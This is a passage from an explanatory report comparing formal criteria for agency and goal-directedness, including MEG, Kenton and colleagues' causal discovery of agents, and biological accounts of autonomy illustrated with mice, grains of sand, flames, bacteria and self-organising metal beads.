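| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that MEG for the actual reward falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of trying. The score does fall up to three squares, but it rises again at four. The right-hand column stays high throughout because the optimal agent always makes for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal, "reach those squares", predicts its behaviour better than its actual reward does. The first row also shows that the search for the best goal gives only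 a lower bound, since it found less than the 37.8 nats that the actual reward provides.

### What the score depends on besides the system

The most serious limit that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge is that the score depends on the choice of variables. Given a flexible enough set of utility functions, any deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions. The mouse that always turns right scores zero for cheese and the full 0.69 nats for turning right. Armstrong and Mindermann's recipe produces the same trivial goal, and users of MEG can exclude it by not using the system's own actions as targets. MacDermott and colleagues add that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes, because writing that text is the model's own action.

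An observer can also get a misleadingly low score by overlooking the right target, or change the score by dividing a variable into finer categories. They conclude that MEG measures the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of such evidence does not show a lack of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, denying that any such measure can be objective.

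MEG depends on the choice of inputs as much as on the choice of targets. Suppose the 0.8 mouse always follows the smell of the cheese, but the smell comes from the wrong side one time in five. If the graph lists the position of the cheese as the mouse's input, MEG is 0.19 nats. If it lists the smell, following the smell is the only optimal policy, and MEG is 0.69 nats. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The mouse behaves the same way in both cases, but the observer's choice of input determines whether its mistakes are attributed to the mouse or to the smell.

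MEG also depends on the conditions in which the system operates. Two policies can agree almost everywhere and still get very different scores if they differ in their first move, because that move may lead them to different situations. For example, two mice might both go straight for cheese in one room and wander in another. If one turns into the first room and the other into the second, only the first mouse will look goal-directed. A goal that predicts well in one setting may also fail in another if it was only correlated with the real goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might help, but leave this for later work.

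MEG is also limited in practice because computing it requires knowing what other policies would have achieved in the same environment, which can't be learned from a recording alone. This is easy to find out in a simulated grid, where the experimenter can run as many policies as necessary, but harder for a natural system. In large environments, the computation itself may be infeasible.

### Other ways to grade a goal

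MEG requires someone to have decided already which variables are the system's outputs. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, had tried to do without that step. He worked with cellular automata, simulated worlds made of cells that change state according to fixed rules, in which nothing marks where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. Any pattern on a finite set of cells counts as a structure, and Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a utility function u is its goal:

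P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) ÷ P(structure)

Here P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put that structure there. If many other structures would have served u equally well, each gets little of the probability. Oesterheld's example is entropy in the physicist's sense, which increases almost everywhere, so we do not say that an object wants to increase it. Simple goals have higher priors, and he expects meaningless structures to end up with constant utility functions, which amount to not caring about anything.

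Oesterheld's method suits things without surfaces, since the observer can apply it to any region. But he specified the probabilities only in outline, and he says that nobody can compute the result. The method also deliberately treats "u is this structure's goal" and "someone who wanted u chose this structure" as the same hypothesis, so it cannot separate a thing's own goals from the purposes for which someone might have made it. Oesterheld wanted to add up the preferences of everything in a world, and the distinction mattered less for that than it does here.

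Xu and Rivera score a policy with a ratio that is high when many randomly drawn goals would have led to it, whereas MEG measures how well the best single goal predicts it. The ratio ranges from zero to infinity, with 1 as the neutral value. To exclude contrived goals, one version draws only sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states or transitions. Xu and Rivera expect policies that suit such functions to plan further ahead.

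The ratio works only in environments with some structure. When Xu and Rivera let each action lead to random places and drew 10,000 reward functions, the optimal policies were spread almost evenly, with the most common one appearing at most three times, so a policy gave little evidence of whether it pursued a goal. They had more success with a simulated taxi, where a classifier learned to tell policies trained on sparse rewards from policies trained on dense ones. But when they changed 70 to 80 actions in some trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifier rated them about as goal-directed as before. They took this as evidence against their classifier, which may have learned to detect how often a policy stays put. They also trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B with either sparse or dense feedback, and a classifier using the models' internal activity could separate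 the two even on a new set of maths problems. However, the spacing of feedback is only loosely analogous to having a goal.

One of MEG's own inventors later helped to write a critique of it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that MEG and similar measures confuse wanting to do something with being able to. They compare a system's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

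GD = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance within its abilities − random performance)

The mouse with the unreliable sense of smell scores (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (0.8 − 0.5) = 1. A mouse that could find the cheese every time but does so only 80% of the time scores 0.6. Systems that do worse than random get negative scores, so the symmetry between seeking and avoiding disappears.

The objection applies to MEG when the graph is fixed, because the score then depends only on performance. An observer can build some inabilities into the graph, as with the smell, but has to know about them first. Everitt and colleagues asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of height, and separately tested how well each model could estimate a block's height. Most of the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, did worse than their abilities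 allowed, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. The method assumes that the system has been given a task and that its abilities are known, so it measures how fully things we already regard as agents use their abilities, and can't be used to determine whether something like a stone is an agent.

More recent work also examines the system's internal activity. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model walk through text mazes to a goal square. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. A score for reaching the goal square would count those moves as random errors, although they followed a pattern. The researchers also decoded a rough map of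 the maze from the model's internal activity, and most of the model's moves made sense given that map.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a Boltzmann policy of the kind MEG uses to the same language model's moves in a maze with a key and a locked door. They tested whether the fitted values could predict moves left out of the fitting, but did not calculate MEG. The values predicted 29.2% of the moves when the model had to answer at once and 45.2% when it could reason first, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Fitting the same kind of policy to a perfect planner's moves recovered much more, so the low figures are probably not due only to the method.

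## The view that an agent would adapt if its actions had different effects

MEG cannot distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that only turns toward the smell, but the two would behave differently in the rebuilt corridor, where the left exit leads to the right end. Kenton and colleagues use experiments of this kind to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They released the work in 2022 and published a journal version in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

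The definition is meant to separate doing something for a reason from doing it by accident. A firm sets a price because it expects a certain profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm found out, it would probably charge something else. A rock in a pipe, by contrast, would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The definition covers only changes that the system has had a chance to learn about, since nothing can adapt to a change it cannot detect.

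### Turning rules into variables

Causal graphs like the corridor's don't explicitly show the rules that connect their variables. For each of these ordinary, "object-level" variables, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable, which represents how the object-level variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism variable of a decision is the policy.

*Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, uses the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn to keep it green. The sprinkler's mechanism variable is his watering policy, and the grass's is the way grass responds to water. Laying a type of grass that needs less water changes the grass's mechanism variable. If Mr Jones then waters less, there is a mechanism edge, meaning an arrow between two mechanism variables, from the grass's to the sprinkler's. The arrow between the sprinkler and the grass themselves runs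 the other way, because the sprinkler affects the grass.

Experimenters therefore have two ways to intervene. They can set an object-level variable on one occasion, for example by painting the grass green overnight, after Mr Jones has settled on his policy. Or they can change a mechanism and leave it changed, so that he can learn about it. Kenton and colleagues explain the difference using repeated runs. A change to a mechanism lasts through all the runs, and the experimenter estimates the policy from many later runs, once learning has settled down, though measuring it exactly would take infinitely many.

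### The icy mouse

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the chosen side with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The three object-level variables are the direction the mouse chooses, its new position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanism variables are, respectively, the mouse's policy, the floor's slipperiness (p) and the cheese's location (q).

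A mouse that sets off to the right gets the cheese if it goes where it intended and the cheese is there, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Going left gives 0.30. The advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so going right is better when p and q are both above one half or both below it. The paper states this rule, and the table's figures follow from it.

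| p (goes where it intends) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.46 | Right |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

Moving the cheese reverses the mouse's best choice. So does making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from where it was heading. Making both changes leaves the best choice the same. Reducing p, the probability that the mouse ends up where it was heading, from 0.75 to 0.55 makes the choice matter less but doesn't change which option is better, so a perfectly rational mouse would behave the same way. An experimenter who tried only that change would wrongly conclude that the ice has no effect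 on the mouse's policy.

### From experiments to a list of agents

Kenton and colleagues give two algorithms. The first turns experimental results into a graph with mechanism edges, and picks out a special class of them called terminal edges:

1. Take any two variables, hold all the others fixed, vary one of the pair and see whether the other changes. If it does, under any setting of the rest, draw an arrow. Repeat this for every pair in both directions.
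2. Take each arrow from the mechanism of one variable, W, to the mechanism of another, V. Make everything that W directly affects stop responding to W, and check that V's mechanism still responds to W's.
3. Restore those links, make everything that V directly affects stop responding to V, and check that the response disappears.
4. Mark the arrow as terminal if it passes both checks.

The check on W's effects shows whether W is a goal in itself for the system or only a means to something else, and the check on V's effects shows whether V's rule changes because of what V causes.

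The second algorithm labels the variables using only the finished graph. If a terminal edge runs from W's mechanism to V's, then V is a decision and W is a utility. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, the experimenter finds arrows to the policy from both the cheese setting and the slipperiness. The arrow from the cheese setting is terminal, because getting the cheese has no further effects in the graph to cut in the check on W. For the check on V, suppose the experimenter always carries the mouse to the right-hand square, whichever way it sets off. Moving the cheese then doesn't change which choice is better, so the policy no longer responds to the cheese setting.

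The arrow from the slipperiness of the ice fails the check on W. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese nine times in ten wherever it ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to how slippery the ice is. The mouse's position is therefore only a means of getting cheese, and the algorithms label it a chance variable. They label the mouse's direction a decision and the cheese a utility.

The check on V's effects also excludes rules that change for other reasons. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender system chooses content to maximise predicted clicks, and its designers fit the predictions to data on past users. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, the prediction rule would change. But predicted clicks have no effects in the graph, so there are none to cut, and the rule still responds to the change in users' behaviour. The arrow is therefore not terminal,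 and predicted clicks do not count as a decision.

Kenton and colleagues also work through a system with no agents, in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. No mechanism responds to any other, so there are no mechanism edges, decisions or utilities, leaving an ordinary causal graph. Researchers in causality usually expect physical laws to be independent in this way. Moving a weather station up a mountain changes the temperature it records, but not the law that relates temperature to altitude. On this view, agents are exceptions to the common assumption in the study of causes that each mechanism is independent of the others.

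Some systems contain several agents. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose what to do. Terminal edges link the actor's policy to the predicted reward and the critic's policy to the accuracy of its predictions. Nothing joins the two pairs, so the algorithms find two agents, neither of which pursues the actual reward. A coarser graph that leaves out the critic has one agent, which does pursue the actual reward. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) proved that this coarser description is a faithful simplification, because interventions on its mechanisms match interventions on the detailed system.

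### What the theorem guarantees

The procedure finds every real decision under fairly mild conditions. The graph must include the agent's utility or something on the way to it, and that variable must matter enough to shape what the agent does. The experimenter must also be able to make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to. Kenton and colleagues warn that under these conditions alone the procedure may also mislabel other things as decisions.

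A theorem with stronger assumptions rules out false positives. If a system really does consist of certain agents with certain decisions and utilities, and five assumptions hold, then the two algorithms recover the true graph exactly, including which decisions belong to which agent.

| Assumption | What it requires | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each agent's decisions affect its own utilities and form one connected group with them, and no two agents share a utility | Two agents with a shared utility look like one, or an agent whose choices directly affect only someone else's utility goes unnoticed |
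| 2 | Every agent knows about the changes and makes the best choice in every situation | An uninformed or confused agent may not respond |
| 3 | An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one | A switch between equally good policies looks like a response to the change |
| 4 | Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges | Something that is not a decision gets labelled as one |
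| 5 | The experimenter can impose any deterministic rule on any variable | The change that would have revealed a decision may be unavailable |

The proof for real decisions is simple. Assumption 5 lets the experimenter give the agent utility 1 for one option and 0 for the other, then swap them. By Assumption 2, the agent switches its choice. If the experimenter now cuts off the decision from its effects, every policy is equally good, and by Assumption 3 the agent stops switching, so the edge passes both checks.

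For variables that aren't decisions, the proof relies on Assumption 4. The theorem therefore assumes that only agents' decisions receive terminal edges, rather than proving it. To check that assumption for an unfamiliar system, an observer would already need to know whether the system was an agent.

A grain of sand on a vibrating tray shows how the assumption could fail. (This example and its numbers do not come from the paper.) The right half of the tray shakes harder than the left, so at each shake the grain crosses to the other half with probability 0.1 if it is on the left and 0.4 if it is on the right. In the long run it spends 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 80% of its time on the left. If someone swaps the two halves, the figure falls to 20%. If both halves shake equally, the grain's position no longer affects how much it gets shaken, and it spends half its time on each side however strong the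 shaking.

The grain's side of the tray and the shaking it receives can be treated as the object-level variables, and its long-run share of time on each side as its policy. The policy responds to how the tray shakes, but only while the grain's position affects the shaking. Both checks therefore succeed, and the algorithms label the grain's side a decision and the shaking a utility. If sand has no goals, as is commonly assumed, this is a false positive.

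The grain doesn't contradict the theorem, because it violates Assumption 4, but this also means the theorem can't settle whether the grain is an agent. Treating the two checks as the definition of agency would make false positives impossible, but the grain would then count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues offer their method both as a definition and as a way to detect agents, and the warning about false positives makes sense only for detection.

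Jørgensen and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an agent's policy must be a rational response in every setting of the other mechanisms, given some utility function and some notion of rationality. Their main notion is best response, meaning that no other policy would give higher average utility. The grain does not qualify, because a grain that wanted to avoid shaking would spend all its time on the quieter side. But the corridor mouse that gets its cheese nine times in ten does not qualify either. A looser notion of rationality would count the mouse as an agent, but probably the grain too.

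They also point out that a constant utility function makes everything an agent, because every policy is then equally good. They call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings. The rock in the pipe never changes its behaviour, so it could only be a trivial agent.

### The dispute with the prediction-based criteria

Kenton and colleagues also object that Orseau and colleagues' agents-and-devices test fails when a system has very few possible behaviours. In the icy mouse example, the mouse makes a single choice between left and right. Recording that choice takes one bit, so no description in terms of a goal could be shorter.

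A calculation with Orseau and colleagues' formulas, which is not in either paper, supports this objection. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, going right is always the best choice. If a mouse goes right on all of T runs, the hypothesis that it has the goal "get the cheese" and an unknown error rate gives the record a probability of 1/(T + 1). The hypothesis that it is a device with an unknown probability of going right gives the same probability. The two hypotheses stay tied no matter how many runs the observer watches, and they would also tie if the mouse sometimes went left.

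The two descriptions no longer tie if the observer also has data from interventions. Suppose the mouse makes the best choice on ten runs under each of the first four settings in the table. Describing the mouse by its goal, still with only one error rate, gives the whole record a probability of 1/41. Describing it as a device with a separate unknown probability for each setting gives 1/11⁴, or 1/14,641. The odds are then about 357 to 1 in favour of "agent". The objection therefore applies mainly to watching a system in a single environment, and less to judging it by prediction.

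MacDermott and colleagues object to *Discovering Agents* in return, although two of them, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, also worked on it. The most serious objection is that someone must label the mechanism variables by hand, and that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. In the MEG paper's example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes there. The algorithms find no agent if the side is labelled as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, but they find one if it is labelled as the mechanism that determines which movement leads to cheese, even though the causal structure is essentially the same. Abel and colleagues also hold that two plausible choices of causal variables can lead to opposite verdicts.

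Repeated runs help distinguish a change in an object-level variable from a change in a mechanism. If the cheese changes sides on every run, its side is an object-level variable. Following visible cheese is then just part of a fixed policy, and the experimenter needs a different, longer-lasting change to test whether the mouse adapts. If the cheese stays on one side for hundreds of runs and then moves to the other for hundreds more, the experimenter has changed a mechanism. But this distinction depends on what counts as one run, and it assumes that learning happens only between runs. That assumption fails for a person who notices mid-run that the exits have been swapped and changes course at once.

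The second complaint is that the test gives only a yes-or-no verdict, which fits neither Dennett's view that agency comes in degrees nor the many cases in between. *Agency from a causal perspective*, which MacDermott and Everitt also helped to write, suggests grading adaptation by how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, how many kinds of change in its environment it can handle, and how many different goals it can take on. Speed, for example, separates a person who puts on a coat when cold from a species that may grow thicker fur over many generations. The post does not combine these measures into a single score, so of the two approaches only MEG currently gives a number.

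MacDermott and colleagues also object that the algorithms are hard to run. Even the mouse example has six variables, which make 30 ordered pairs, and in principle the experimenter must test each pair under every setting of the other four variables. When a reader raised this difficulty in a comment on an online summary of the paper by Kenton and colleagues, Everitt replied that the work's main value was to clarify concepts, and that he thought it almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms existed.

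### Carey's objection and Everitt's reply

In the same online discussion, Ryan Carey, whom the paper thanks for comments, raised a more basic problem. The definition works well once someone has drawn a graph that separates the policy from the rules of the environment, but physical systems don't come with that separation. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. He also asked whether an ant decides to fight because something in it represents a wish to save its queen and, if so, how accurate its beliefs about the battle must be. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and concluded that the paper shows how hard it is to identify agents more than it shows how to identify them.

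Carey also pointed out that an action cannot retroactively influence the policy that produced it. Only some representation of the action's influence, such as a memory or a belief, can affect the policy, and the graph doesn't show where that representation is.

Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on a division of the variables, but replied that repetition provides a natural one. An appendix to the paper shows how this works for a gambler who repeatedly chooses between the arms of a slot machine and receives a reward. He treated the reflex and the ant as having agency that came from evolution, much as a thermostat's comes from its designers.

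In a two-round game, the gambler's policy in round two depends on the arm they pulled in round one and the reward they received, and that reward depends on the machine's payout rule. If the graph omits the round-one arm and reward, a single arrow from the payout rule to the round-two policy replaces the chain that ran through the reward. Merging the two rounds then leaves one policy and one payout rule. Observing the merged policy means observing it in round two, while intervening on it means setting it in both rounds. The remaining arrow from the payout rule to the policy is terminal, so the arm is a decision and the reward is a utility.

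This answers Carey's point about actions that influence their own causes. The arrow that seems to run backwards stands for a chain of events that runs forwards through earlier rounds. The gambler's memory is the representation, and the experimenter doesn't have to locate it because the merged graph leaves out the details.

The appendix doesn't fully answer what counts as a policy. It starts from a graph in which the results of round one affect the gambler's *policy* in round two. One could instead draw the arrows straight to the gambler's next choice and say that the gambler has always followed one fixed rule, "pull the arm that has paid best so far". No mechanism would then respond to any other, and the gambler would not count as an agent.

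The same choice arises for the grain of sand. It is not an agent if its last position and the last shake are ordinary causes of its next position, because it then follows one fixed law, but it is an agent if they help shape its policy. Most people would classify the gambler's memory as policy and the grain's position as an ordinary cause, but repetition alone does not justify the distinction.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if none of the low-level mechanisms behind a high-level variable ever responds to another mechanism, then that variable is at most a trivial agent. The proof requires that experimenters can reproduce every high-level intervention at the low level, and that the high-level description keeps different values of the variable's causes distinct.

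The result does not rule out mice as agents, even though mice consist of particles that obey fixed laws. It covers only descriptions that build the mouse's policy out of low-level laws, and learning changes the state of the mouse's brain without changing those laws. Someone must first decide that certain brain states count as part of a policy, and Carey was asking about that decision.

Everitt's reply works even less well for a system that acts only once, since there is no earlier round for its policy to depend on. Suppose an inexperienced mouse gets a single run on the ice and goes right. One move is weak evidence of its policy. If every probability of going right was equally likely beforehand, there is still a one in four chance that the mouse is more inclined to go left. Worse, the mouse has had no chance to learn about the ice or the cheese, so even an excellent learner would behave the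 same way whatever the experimenter did to p and q. Testing a thousand inexperienced mice once each would give a good estimate of their average policy, but those mice would also have had no chance to learn.

Kenton and colleagues note that people can be told when the effects of their actions change, so an experimenter could test whether people adapt by giving them different information and comparing their one-off choices. With a computer program, someone could run copies many times or study the code to work out how it would adapt, although anyone reading the code would again have to decide which parts make up the policy.

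If a system acts only once and nobody can inform it, copy it or work out its behaviour from its construction, the experiment is impossible. Its failure to respond would not show that it isn't an agent, because the procedure is guaranteed to find a decision only when the policy can respond to the change. The definition concerns what the system *would* do, so there may still be a correct answer, but we could not find it by observation.

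## The view that an agent must act to keep itself in existence

According to a tradition in theoretical biology, a system that adapts is an agent only if its goal is its own, meaning that its continued existence depends on achieving it. The grain of sand on the shaking tray adapts when someone swaps the two halves, but it has no such goal. It remains the same grain when it lands on the rougher half, and only an observer could say that it had done badly.

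*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) points out that behaviour can look almost the same whether or not anyone is acting. Apart from a split second at the edge, a person who dives off a cliff moves much like a person who falls. The paper also argues that having a goal means being able to fail, as an animal can fail to find food. Following the law of gravitation is not a goal for a planet, because the planet cannot fail to do it. The paper argues that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if the standard of failure comes from outside it, as when a program optimises a function that somebody else fixed.

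Their most ambitious argument is that agents must mark themselves off from their surroundings. If an observer had to do it for them, that observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, for whom an artefact has its identity on loan from the people who recognise it, while an organism owns its identity. But the regress shows only that if there are any observers, at least some of them do not depend on anyone else for their boundaries. A robot could still be an agent whose boundary and goal came from one of those observers.

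### Three conditions for agency

On this view, an agent must first be an individual. A cell is one because its chemical reactions make the membrane that holds them together, whereas the lamp, pen and paper on a desk form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues generalise the cell example to any network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so any of them would tend to run down in isolation. The network's environment consists of the outside processes that affect it and that it affects in turn.

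An agent must also be the source of what it does. One might say that the source is whatever supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and steers with slight movements of its wings. Statistical measures of influence do not help with the diver, because gravity and the air dominate almost the whole fall. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on modulation, which means changing the conditions under which the system and its environment interact. If S is the state of the system and E the state of the environment, then

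dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

The first two equations are symmetrical because the change on each side depends on both states. Q stands for all the conditions that shape the interaction, such as the solid ground under the diver's feet. The third equation breaks the symmetry because, during some interval T, the system's own state changes some of those conditions. The diver's muscles end the contact with the ground, and gravity then causes the fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as another variable.

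Finally, the modulation must serve a norm that the system itself generates. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but it is not an action because it serves no goal of theirs. A cell's norms come from its precariousness. It needs food and constant repair, so some conditions are good for it and others bad, whatever an observer thinks. Modulation is adaptive if it helps maintain some of the processes that make up the system.

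Barandiaran and colleagues give these verdicts:

| Interaction | Is the system an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction serve its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
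| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism helps to steer it toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each verdict applies to one interaction, not to the whole organism. The kitten is not an agent when it is being warmed, but it may be one a minute later when it crawls toward the milk.

According to Barandiaran and colleagues, agents need not be alive. A habit or a pattern of brain activity could qualify if it sustained itself through the behaviour it produced. This gives them an answer to the objection that people sometimes act against their own survival. A soldier who chooses to die for a cause may be maintaining a set of commitments rather than a body. But allowing more kinds of thing to count as the self makes it easier to find one that fits any given behaviour.

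Alvaro Moreno, a philosopher of biology, has developed a stricter version of the view with several colleagues. *On the origin of autonomy* (2014) requires a system's constraints to keep regenerating one another, which is called closure. A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being used up by it, such as a membrane that slows the escape of molecules. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) use closure to explain what a biological function is. The heart's function is to pump blood, for example, because pumping helps maintain the body, which in turn maintains the heart.

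Closure also makes a system fragile, because a change in one constraint can alter others, and the organisation may drift until it falls apart. Moreno's remedy is self-regulation. Barandiaran and colleagues report that Moreno and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo count a chemical system as a minimal autonomous agent when it actively constrains its boundary conditions to maintain itself. One of the simplest examples is a cell that pumps ions across its membrane against their concentration gradient.

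### A candle flame and a bacterium

A candle flame's heat melts the wax, the wick draws up the liquid, and more heat turns it into vapour, which burns. The hot gases rise and draw in fresh air. *Defining Agency* does not discuss flames, so the verdicts that follow are this report's own, based on the paper's conditions.

The flame appears to meet the individuality condition as worded. Melting, the flow up the wick, burning and the draught each depend on another of the four and make another possible, and each would stop without the rest. Moreno's closure is harder to meet because the flame does not make its wick, though it does make some of its constraints. The incoming air cools the rim of the candle, which stays solid and forms a cup for the melted wax.

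Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that the simplest dissipative structures have only one part, the overall pattern, and one function, keeping that pattern going, so it makes little sense to speak of their organisation. A candle flame with a draught, a cup and a pool of wax is somewhat more differentiated.

The flame also has something like a norm, since it goes out if there is too little oxygen. If a cell's need for food makes some conditions good or bad for the cell, the flame's need for oxygen seems to do the same for the flame. *Living systems* observes that we do not say a flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve its existence. That is true of how people talk, but a definition of agency should explain why we speak differently about the cell.

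The clearest difference is in modulation. A system begins to act only when it controls some of the conditions on which it depends. When oxygen runs low in a closed jar, the flame dims, gives off less heat and draws in air more weakly, which makes the shortage worse. Barandiaran has a similar reason for not calling tornadoes and convection cells full agents. Both have a rudimentary kind of self, and a tornado has effects on its surroundings that are its own, but it can do nothing to survive when the weather changes.

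The cup of wax makes this verdict less certain. The flame makes the cup, and the cup changes how fuel reaches the flame, which makes the flame last longer. Under a literal reading of the definition, that might be adaptive modulation. But the flame does not make a deeper cup when fuel is short, and the case against counting the flame as an agent depends largely on a remark by Barandiaran and colleagues that agents modulate their interactions systematically and repeatedly.

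A bacterium in a sugar gradient changes its behaviour with its circumstances. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs separated by random tumbles, and its runs are longer where there is more food. It detects only how the sugar concentration changes over time, not its own position, but on average it moves toward the sugar. In the equations, p would be how often its flagella reverse their rotation. The food then sustains the metabolism that builds and powers the flagella.

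In the table, the bacterium's metabolism helps to steer it. Suppose instead that its swimming machinery worked the same way whether or not it was short of food, and led it just as readily to a chemical it could not digest. Natural selection might explain why the machinery is usually helpful, but the bacterium's present needs would not help guide its movement. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether reflexes of this kind count as agency. Excluding them would mean that much animal behaviour no longer counts, while including them would mean that a norm can be the system's own without influencing what the system does.

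### Scrambling a system's information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics*, turn a related idea into a calculation. They ask which of a system's correlations with its surroundings are causally necessary for it to go on existing. To find out, one scrambles the correlations, leaves everything else as it was, and works out how well the system then maintains itself. "Existing" here means staying in a low-entropy state, that is, within a small part of the range of states the system could be in. The comparison is therefore of how much order is left at a chosen time τ, which is related to how long the system lasts but is not the same thing:

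value of the information = entropy at τ after scrambling − entropy at τ without scrambling

In an invented example, a forager has food on its left or its right, each equally likely. It starts facing the food nine times in ten and goes the way it is facing. If it reaches the food, it ends up in a single intact state, and if not, it decays into one of 1,000 equally likely states. Its final entropy is 0.33 + 0.1 × 6.91 = 1.02 nats. To scramble the information, we pair foragers and food at random, keeping half of the foragers facing each way and half of the food on each side. Only half of the foragers then find food, and the final entropy is 0.69 + 0.5 × 6.91 = 4.15 nats. The foragers had only 0.37 nats of information about the food, but losing it raised their final entropy by 3.13 nats.

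A stone would last just as long after scrambling, so its information has no value. The measure thus distinguishes things that last because of how they are matched to their surroundings from other things that last. Applying it requires a boundary between system and environment, the time τ, the probabilities of the starting states of both, and the rules by which they change. Unlike the prediction-based criteria, it requires no list of candidate goals, since continued existence is the only goal involved.

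The result for a flame could depend on which starting states are chosen. If they are all lit candles in ordinary rooms, scrambling moves each flame to another ordinary room and makes little difference. If they include places with and without wax, the flames will all start where there is wax, and scrambling will move many of them to places without it. Those flames will go out, so flames will count as having valuable information about wax, even though they modulate nothing. Scrambling the starting states is not enough for the bacterium, which picks up most of its information as it swims. An experimenter would have to keep scrambling what the bacterium senses.

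*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* applies the approach to a model of foraging. Such a model can show which information is useful to the foragers, but it does not test whether the measure could have identified them as agents, because the modeller has already decided that they are.

### Metal beads that move toward more current

At least one non-living structure appears to do something like looking for fuel, which a flame cannot do. Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015), in *End-Directed Evolution and the Emergence of Energy-Seeking Behavior in a Complex System*, put between 10 and 60 chromium beads, each 4 mm across, in a dish of oil. They placed one electrode about 4 cm above the oil and another in the oil, in a ring around the beads, and applied about 26,000 volts. The beads gathered into strings, and when one string touched the ring, the current rose sharply. The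 beads then formed a branching "tree" that swayed from side to side and slid along the ring, and that would fall apart without the voltage.

The researchers tracked the tree's rate of entropy production, which is the voltage times the current divided by the temperature. The voltage was constant and the temperature of the oil varied by less than 0.1 degrees, so in practice this rate rose and fell with the current.

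To see whether the movement had a direction, the experimenters moved the upper electrode off centre and used two plastic gates to keep a tree where the current was lower. The tree moved back and forth between the gates until the experimenters opened one, and then moved to where the current was higher. When they tilted the dish by 5 degrees for 5 seconds to dislodge a tree from where it had settled, the tree went back. When they coated part of the ring with a high-resistance material, a tree moved up to the edge of the coating and then backed away. When they cut off a branch, the beads rejoined the tree, sometimes in a different arrangement, and the current returned to its earlier level.

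Kondepudi and colleagues call this energy-seeking behaviour and say that no theory yet explains it. An ordinary resistor at constant voltage does the opposite. It heats up, so its resistance rises and the current falls.

The experiments show that moving toward a source of energy is not enough to distinguish bacteria from flames and other non-living structures. Unlike the grain of sand, the tree needs what it moves toward in order to exist. The definition in *Defining Agency* has difficulty excluding the tree, because the tree's movement along the ring changes how much current it receives, and the current maintains the tree. Moreno's account excludes the tree more easily, because the tree does not make its own beads.

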